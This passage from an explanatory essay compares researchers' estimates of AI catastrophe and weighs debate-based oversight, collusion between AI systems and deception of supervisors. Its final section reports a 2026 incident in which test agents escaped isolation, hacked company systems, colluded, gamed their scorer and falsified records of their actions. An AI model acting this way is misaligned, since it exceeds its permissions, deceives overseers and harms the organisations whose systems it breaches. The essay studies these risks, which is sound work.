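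Bensinger also noticed that Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had respondents choose from a list of percentages, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. People may take such a list to mean that a low answer is normal. The inclusion of MIRI's staff in Bensinger's survey can't explain the whole difference, because the median was still 26% without them or the people who named no employer.

### How outsiders answer

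Outside AI safety, people mostly give lower figures. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports AI experts' forecasts from May and June 2026 of a narrower outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI matches or beats the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, and 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then.

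Christiano's 2023 estimate of 20% was for the death of more than half of humanity. Any disaster that kills half of humanity within five years also meets the experts' 10% threshold, so the median expert was less worried than Christiano even when assuming rapid progress. By this comparison, Christiano, an oversight optimist, is closer to the pessimists than to the median expert.

The same organisation made the most determined attempt to bring two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an eight-week debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Everyone used the same definition of existential catastrophe, which was extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to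 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The concerned group's 20% puts them near the oversight optimists, so this was a debate between people like Christiano and people who think the danger is remote. The concerned group's final odds were about 200 times the other group's. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also gave nearly the same median probability, 88% and 90%, that AI will exceed humans in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100.

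Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group said 2045 and the sceptics said 2450. The researchers also asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. On that question the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, so the gap between their odds shrank from a factor of about 200 to less than two. Neither group had changed its mind, but the sceptics expected many of the same troubles to come much later and be less severe.

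No study has put MIRI's researchers and oversight optimists through the eight-week exercise that Rosenberg and colleagues ran. If its results are any guide, the two sides would understand each other better afterwards but change their estimates very little.

### Two groups or a continuum

Answers to shared questions look more like a continuum than two groups, one near Yudkowsky and the other near Christiano. At the 2026 summit, people gave figures from 5% to 95%, most commonly in the twenties. People whose comments Bensinger published had put the risk of AI not doing what its developers intended at 2%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 56%, 66%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 96%, among other figures.

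Several well-known researchers give estimates in the upper middle of the range. In Carlsmith's exercise, Kokotajlo put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 65%. In 2026, he thought AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, but he gave no deadline. David Duvenaud's estimate is higher, at 85%, though it is a general p(doom) and might cover more outcomes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the researchers David Krueger and Andrew Critch are also usually placed between 50% and 90%, but an estimate in that range is not very informative without an outcome and a date.

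Some of these people don't fit either side's account. Krueger and Duvenaud worry that humans could lose control gradually as AI replaces them in companies and governments, even if no AI seizes power. Someone with this view could think AI-assisted oversight will work quite well and still expect a bad future.

Eli Lifland answered Carlsmith's questions and arrived at 30%, and put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. Buck Shlegeris, commenting on the summit survey, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Geoffrey Irving's estimate is about 50%. No obvious line separates optimists from pessimists among these people.

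The estimates form a continuum, with one institution, MIRI, near the top. The cluster at 50% and above in the summit survey could be a second group, but some people may also choose 50% because they have no idea. Irving got his 50% by taking the middle of a range from 10% to 90%. MIRI's staff gave higher estimates than other researchers in Bensinger's survey, which suggests that people who work together come to similar views, or that people with similar views choose to work together.

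### Measuring the gap

How far apart two p(doom) estimates are depends on the scale. Readers can compare them in percentage points, as odds, or by the implied probability that doom doesn't happen.

| Estimates | Gap in points | Factor in odds | Factor in chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 0.01% and 10% | 10 | 1,111 | 1.1 |
| 10% and 50% | 40 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 50% and 90% | 40 | 9 | 5 |
| Shah's 4% and Soares's 77% | 73 | 80 | 4 |
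| Christiano's 22% and 95% for Yudkowsky | 73 | 67 | 16 |

An estimate of 50% is halfway between 10% and 90%, both in percentage points and in odds. Moving from 10% to 50% takes evidence that is nine times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, and moving from 50% to 90% takes equally strong evidence. But the chance of survival falls by less than half in the first move, from 90% to 50%, and by four fifths in the second, from 50% to 10%. Someone who thinks mainly about the proportional change in survival would therefore place Irving much closer to Shah than to Yudkowsky.

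The gap between 22% and 95% is about six doublings of the odds. Six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, would nearly close it. But people rarely agree on which way a piece of evidence points, and Soares thinks several years of well-behaved chatbots are no evidence either way. The two figures are also hard to compare, because Christiano's 22% allows for precautions, while the 95% comes from lists that don't state its conditions. Shah's and Soares's estimates used the same deadline and nearly the same outcome, so the factor of 80 between them is a better measurement, though it dates from 2021.

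Measured in odds, LeCun's estimate is further from 10% than 10% is from 95%, but odds can mislead at the very low end. Thorstad's 0.00002% and Aschenbrenner's 0.5% differ by a factor of about 25,000, more than any gap in the table, yet both men thought the danger was slight. Nobody can estimate a risk of one in five million from philosophical arguments. Percentage points are usually more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability.

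### Whether the numbers mean anything

All these comparisons assume that the numbers measure something. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they measure too little for governments to rely on. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reposted in 2026, they argue that p(doom) serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They object that people trust these estimates as if they came from a tested method, as numbers usually do, but they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

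Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can look at past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

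A forecaster can also work from a reliable theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he knows the man is searching a set of six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can similarly estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with records of past impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same contrast using John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. He calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone who doubted his figure could recalculate it from the records, which nobody can do with Hubinger's 10%.

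Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a problem of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government that restricts the release of open AI models owes the people who would have benefited from them an explanation that doesn't rest on a guess. They don't object to researchers or companies using such forecasts, and Narayanan advises the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026.

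The economist and journalist Tim Harford has a more practical worry, that exchanging p(doom) estimates may be a way to avoid serious conversations about AI. In the Financial Times in September 2026, he noted that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting respectable by insisting on clear outcomes and deadlines, then waiting to see who was right. This doesn't work well when the outcome is everyone's death. Harford also described a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether people would get that power from its mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast might not have saved it.

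Defenders of the numbers don't usually claim that a tested method produced them. Carlsmith's reviewers were asked only for "rough subjective probabilities", on the grounds that even these were better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". The instructions used a bet to explain what such a number means. If someone would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on 1 than when a particular person becomes president, they think that person's chance is below 10%. A probability in this sense can accurately describe what someone believes even if the belief is badly mistaken.

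The other defence is that people can find disagreements in numbers that they would miss in words. Nanda and Kokotajlo could both have said that alignment was "hard" and that AI was "a serious risk". Only their answers to the separate steps show that they agreed about the difficulty of alignment and disagreed about what would follow. In 2023 Bensinger circulated a form that asked for probabilities on a series of claims about AI. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, filled it in, and a more worried reader could tell from her answers that the two of them disagreed most about whether researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem in time and whether governments would act sensibly.

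Tang's answers also puzzled people, because she seemed to think that AI better than the best scientists would exist by 2035 but not by 2100. She explained that technology would have improved human scientists so much by 2100 that AI would no longer be ahead of them. If a survey had asked only for a number, her answer would have looked like a mistake. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used almost the same definition of advanced AI in a survey of experts.

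Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat 25% as a measurement. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is, since leaving AI companies alone also exposes people to a risk they didn't choose. From the estimates, it can at least learn that informed people disagree enormously, and on which points. A change of wording or mood would normally shift someone's odds by far less than a factor of 80, so the 80-fold gap between Soares and Shah in 2021 shows that they held very different views. The gap between 30% and 22% is too small to show that one person is more worried than another.

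Short-term forecasts haven't yet shown whose judgement to trust, though they might eventually. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts on the various risks did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Most of the short-term questions from the 2023 debate between concerned people and sceptics will resolve by 2030. The answer to the best of these questions, whether testers would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, should close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

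## Why the two sides still disagree

Even people who are estimating the same thing give very different answers. In 2021 Soares's odds of catastrophe by 2070 were about 80 times Shah's, and Tegmark's odds of losing control if companies race to build advanced AI are at least nine times Christiano's. Part of the gap comes from disagreement over a technical question, whether AI systems can help people supervise other systems that are smarter than any human. The two sides also disagree about whether people will get useful warnings before a disaster and how to turn so much uncertainty into a number.

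### How debate works

Developers trained the first popular chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method works only while raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Christiano, who helped invent it, told reporters in October 2026 that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit.

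Irving, Christiano and Amodei designed debate for questions too hard for a rater alone. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a million lines of AI-written code is safe to install. One AI system argues that it is, and another that it isn't. The second claims that one function sends customers' passwords to an outside address. The first replies that this function runs only during testing, and the second points to a line that switches it on for real customers. By now they are arguing about a single line, which a programmer can read in a minute. The programmer decides who won, and training rewards the winner.

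Over many rounds, each system should get better at finding flaws in the other's claims and at avoiding flaws in its own. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, honesty becomes the winning strategy, even for a system that does not aim to be honest.

The original paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), supports this hope with a result from the theory of computation. A judge who can check only fairly short arguments can settle any question whose answer has a short proof, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger. PSPACE includes the question of who wins from a given position in many board games.

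Proving that White wins would require covering every possible reply by Black, and there could be more of these than atoms in the universe. In a debate, Black's side plays only the reply it thinks best, White's side answers, and so on. The judge therefore follows only one line of play to the end.

The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. The paper also included a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels.

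### What the experiments found

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models debate a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When weaker language models acted as judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

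In that study the debaters' main advantage was having the text. A superintelligence would also reason better than its judge, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But on questions with no hidden text, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

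Tegmark, whose p(doom) is above 90%, helped write *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which examines how supervision weakens as the gap in ability grows. Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive the other, and rated them on the Elo scale from chess. A chess player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. They also considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which people then trust to supervise the next.

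For a final model 400 points above the first supervisor, the estimated chance that supervision would succeed was about 52% in debate, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% at catching hidden flaws in code and 9% in a war game. These estimates fell further as the gap widened.

These figures are extrapolated from games between fairly weak models, and 52% isn't a chance of survival. If a supervisor catches half of all deceptions, an AI that needs ten independent deceptions to succeed has only a 0.1% chance of getting through all ten. If it needs just one success in ten tries, its chance is 99.9%. So the same result could be reassuring or alarming, depending on what an AI has to do to escape and what happens when people catch it trying.

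Irving's theoretical work deals with a different problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020. A dishonest debater could break a question into many plausible steps and hide a mistake among them. An honest opponent might know that the conclusion was wrong but be unable to find the mistake, and the judge would then have no reason to believe the opponent.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules so that the opponent gives a probability for each step instead of having to find the exact mistake. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof requires the answer to be stable, which roughly means tiny changes to these probabilities can't reverse it. Nobody knows how many important questions meet this condition.

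Even perfect debate would not be enough by itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving also helped write in 2025, adds that the system must stay honest after developers start using it, and that people must use it only where they can tolerate some errors. An AI that gives one wrong answer in a thousand may be fine for reviewing research papers, but not for controlling weapons.

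### Whether judges can tell, and whether rivals stay rivals

Christiano's hope for AI-assisted research rests partly on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that this is true in almost every area of research and development. Someone who could never design a better battery can still measure how long one lasts. If alignment is similar, AI systems could propose methods and people could choose the good ones.

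Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is an exception. According to Kraus, they claim that people can't tell good proposals for aligning AI from bad ones. They accept that AI could help people see inside other AI systems, but point out that people may see a problem without being able to fix it. They also think an AI able to find a solution by itself would already be too clever to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough to consistently avoid murdering people.

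The history of the field gives the pessimists some support, because Yudkowsky and Christiano have read each other's ideas for years and still disagree about which ones could work. But they were mostly arguing about systems that nobody had built. The judge of a debate could ask for an experiment, although nobody can test a method on a superintelligence without first building one.

Debate also depends on the two systems remaining opponents. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate even if they wanted completely different things. One system might approve another's dangerous design in return for half the universe, provided it could verify that the other would keep the bargain.

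The researcher Carl Shulman described a simpler danger in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Patel. Many safety plans rely on one AI to police the others. If the AIs all have the goal of taking over and find a way to act at the same time, none will stop the others. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment may be enough to prevent collusion on this scale. Irving hopes that well-designed training can reward an AI more for exposing a rival than for covering for it.

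Researchers could test much of this by training debaters to collude or hide mistakes on questions whose answers only the researchers know, then measuring how often judges notice. Resolution, Irving's nonprofit, plans scaled-down experiments and mathematical models meant to capture the problems that arise above human level. Irving told Reed that negative results would be useful too, since proof of a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down or ruling out a dangerous training method.

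A clear failure in an oversight experiment would probably persuade some optimists. A success would do less to persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, because the AI being tested would still be too weak to kill anyone. Irving partly shares this concern, since he expects a "phase shift" above human level.

### One attempt, or many attempts before it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people have to align a dangerously capable AI on the first critical try, because everyone dies if they fail. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The problem is lethal, in his view, because they have neither the textbook nor a second chance. He returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay on "irretrievability", which Shapira (2026) discussed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate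 Reaction*.

Christiano agreed about the first critical try. He objected that Yudkowsky often slid from this to a much stronger claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Surgeons had one chance with their first heart-transplant patient, but they had practised on dogs for years. (The patient lived for 18 days.)

Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot from small-scale versions of alignment failures, but he was more worried about whether companies would act on the lessons. Builders have to change the design of a bridge that falls down, but a company can build a more capable AI without solving alignment, as long as its current one sells. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but didn't make the science much harder. He also expected AI to be very useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically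 dangerous.

Soares thinks present systems give people little practice at handling systems that could destroy humanity. He told Exame, in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to do so. He compared companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps but doesn't make the potion of immortality work.

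Kraus's suggestion that methods might keep working from one generation of AI to the next depends on how fast AI improves. If a slightly better generation arrives every year, developers have a year to study each failure. But Christiano now thinks automated research could soon produce years of progress in a few months. A method could then stop working before anyone had finished investigating the previous failure. His faster timeline weakens the case for optimism he made in 2022, even if he was right then about how science works.

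The evidence on fixes is mixed so far. According to the introduction to Christiano's November lectures, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano himself called the available fixes "promising but partial".

If a remedy that researchers developed on one generation of models kept working on the next two or three with little adjustment, while independent testers looked for hidden cheating, that would support the optimists, whereas having to start again each time would support the pessimists. Neither result would completely settle the disagreement, because people can't safely rehearse the last and most important transition.

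### Two ways to multiply

Suppose six things must all go wrong for AI to cause a disaster, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of disaster is 26% (0.8 to the power of 6). Now suppose that people survive only if five safeguards all hold, and each has a 60% chance of holding if the earlier ones have. The chance that all five hold is 8% (0.6 to the power of 5), so the chance of disaster is 92%. The odds of disaster are 33 times as high in the second case as in the first, though none of the individual figures is extreme.

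Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI makes a conjunctive argument, in which every step has to happen for catastrophe to follow. Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) makes a disjunctive argument, in which any one of several failures is enough. People kept asking Soares how he could be so sure that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe, and he answered that the narrow target was survival.

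Soares thought a leading AI developer would need a workable plan for using AI to make the world safe, enough time to carry it out, and a solution to alignment. It would also have to be run well enough to use them properly. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, compared with his estimate a year earlier of 77% by 2070.

Yudkowsky has another objection to long lists of steps, which is that they invite what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him about an even chance at each one, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the later ones should go up.

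A list of safeguards can mislead in the same way. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each safeguard has a 90% chance of holding if they are competent and a 30% chance if they aren't. The average is still 60%, but the chance of disaster falls from 92% to 70% because the safeguards tend to hold or fail together. Similarly, if each of the six steps to disaster has a 95% chance in an unlucky world and a 65% chance in a lucky one, the chance of disaster rises from 26% to 41%. The odds of disaster from the two lists now differ by a factor of 3.5 instead of 33.

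It also matters whether every safeguard has to work or just one. Any one of the "saving throws" Christiano described in 2019 would be enough to prevent disaster. Five independent saving throws, each with a 60% chance of working, would leave about a 1% chance of disaster (0.4⁵).

The two sides disagree about what happens by default, and arithmetic can't settle that. Soares thinks AI systems will end up with fatal goals unless people get several difficult things right. Someone who expects training to produce roughly what developers intend will think disaster requires a series of mistakes.

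People can check some items on Soares's list, such as whether a leading developer has a workable plan. Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have one for aligning superintelligence. That supports Soares on this item, but it doesn't show that he is right to require all the others.

Christiano doesn't think anyone knows enough to be confident either way. In 2022 he wrote that Yudkowsky had raised many good considerations but had drawn much stronger conclusions than his arguments supported. In 2026 Christiano still thought a reasonable person might say 10%, 50% or 90%.

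Soares treats this much uncertainty as a warning in itself. In an interview that Correio Braziliense published as *Grandes empresas de IA deveriam ser fechadas* (2026), he imagined an engineer who gave a bridge a 90% chance of standing but had never built that kind of bridge and didn't understand the materials. He said nobody should cross it, and that the engineer's estimate would not mean the bridge really had a 90% chance. He also said that a 10% estimate of the risk from AI was too low.

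He told Exame that his book's title is like saying "if our bus goes over that cliff, we'll die". A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but the passengers should stop the bus before they discuss the exact probability.

Both analogies are good arguments for stopping, and someone whose p(doom) is 15% could accept them. They don't support a p(doom) of 95% without a further claim because, as Kraus puts it, "Uncertainty cuts both ways". An ignorant engineer's bridge is likely to fall because most ways of putting steel together won't carry traffic. Soares believes that most goals an AI might acquire would likewise be fatal to people, but Christiano doubts this.

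### How each side read the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

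METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, and Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, described the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them had been communicating, and 700 worked together on the attack. Most of the attackers were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their tests. Some volunteered to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and some experimented with falsifying records of what they had done.

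Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during tests, in apparently smaller incidents, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that some critics mainly blamed the companies' security. The blogger Scott Alexander took this possibility seriously in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. The models were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards, and it may have set up the test badly. But he still considered the incident misalignment, because safety researchers had always worried that an AI would pursue its assigned task by means nobody wanted.

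Soares called the attack "GPT's first felony", according to DT Next's *Loss of control*, though he also described alignment as an engineering problem that people could solve with enough time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published that September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien stressed how slowly the facts came out. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. At the end of July the company partly explained what had happened, and in August outsiders learned that it was much worse than the first announcements implied.

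Soares thought the AI company employees' letter about pacing development was too little, too late, according to Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

People who work closely with AI companies were shaken too. Cotra felt that, compared with the cheating she knew about six months earlier, the incident was more than half of the way to a full AI takeover, and she wasn't sure that people would get another warning before it was too late. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most disturbed by how the agents communicated and made sacrifices for each other. In *Import AI 471* (2026), he wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot".

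The cooperation is a problem for any plan that relies on AI systems to police each other. Some of these agents gave up their own chance of success to help others, so designers can't assume that an agent will always act out of self-interest. This doesn't show that debate would fail, because the agents weren't opponents in a debate, where each is rewarded for exposing the other.

The incident is also mixed evidence about early warnings. As Christiano had predicted in 2022, people saw a serious failure before AI could do irreversible harm. But Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI seems to have found out several days later that its own AI was responsible, according to Astral Codex Ten. Christiano now thinks the companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go badly wrong.

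Christiano concluded that misaligned AI was "not just a theoretical possibility". He gave his estimates of 4% for one year and 15% for three about two weeks after the investigators' report, so they already reflect it. If he raised his one-year estimate in November, it seems to have been mainly because of new evidence about how fast AI is progressing.

Christiano probably didn't move further because he had expected something like this. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Evidence someone already expected can't change their mind much. Suppose incidents like these are twice as likely in a world where AI will take over as in one where it won't. Someone who started with a 22% chance of takeover should move to 36%, and someone who started at 95% should move to 97%. To move from 22%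 to 95%, a person would have to think the incidents were 67 times as likely in the takeover world.

Companies reward AI agents for high scores and don't yet know how to stop them cheating, so incidents of cheating could easily happen even if people eventually solve the problem.

Mowshowitz agrees with Christiano that humanity could struggle to recover if much more capable agents did the same thing, but he suspects that many people don't believe it. He also thinks such agents might be deterred by the consequences.

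The agents in July did not attempt a complete takeover. If later agents repeatedly attempted one, even after developers had tried to train the behaviour out of them, that would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists. It would be evidence for the optimists if several generations of capable agents had real opportunities to seize control and did not take them, though Soares would want to know whether the agents had realised they were being watched.
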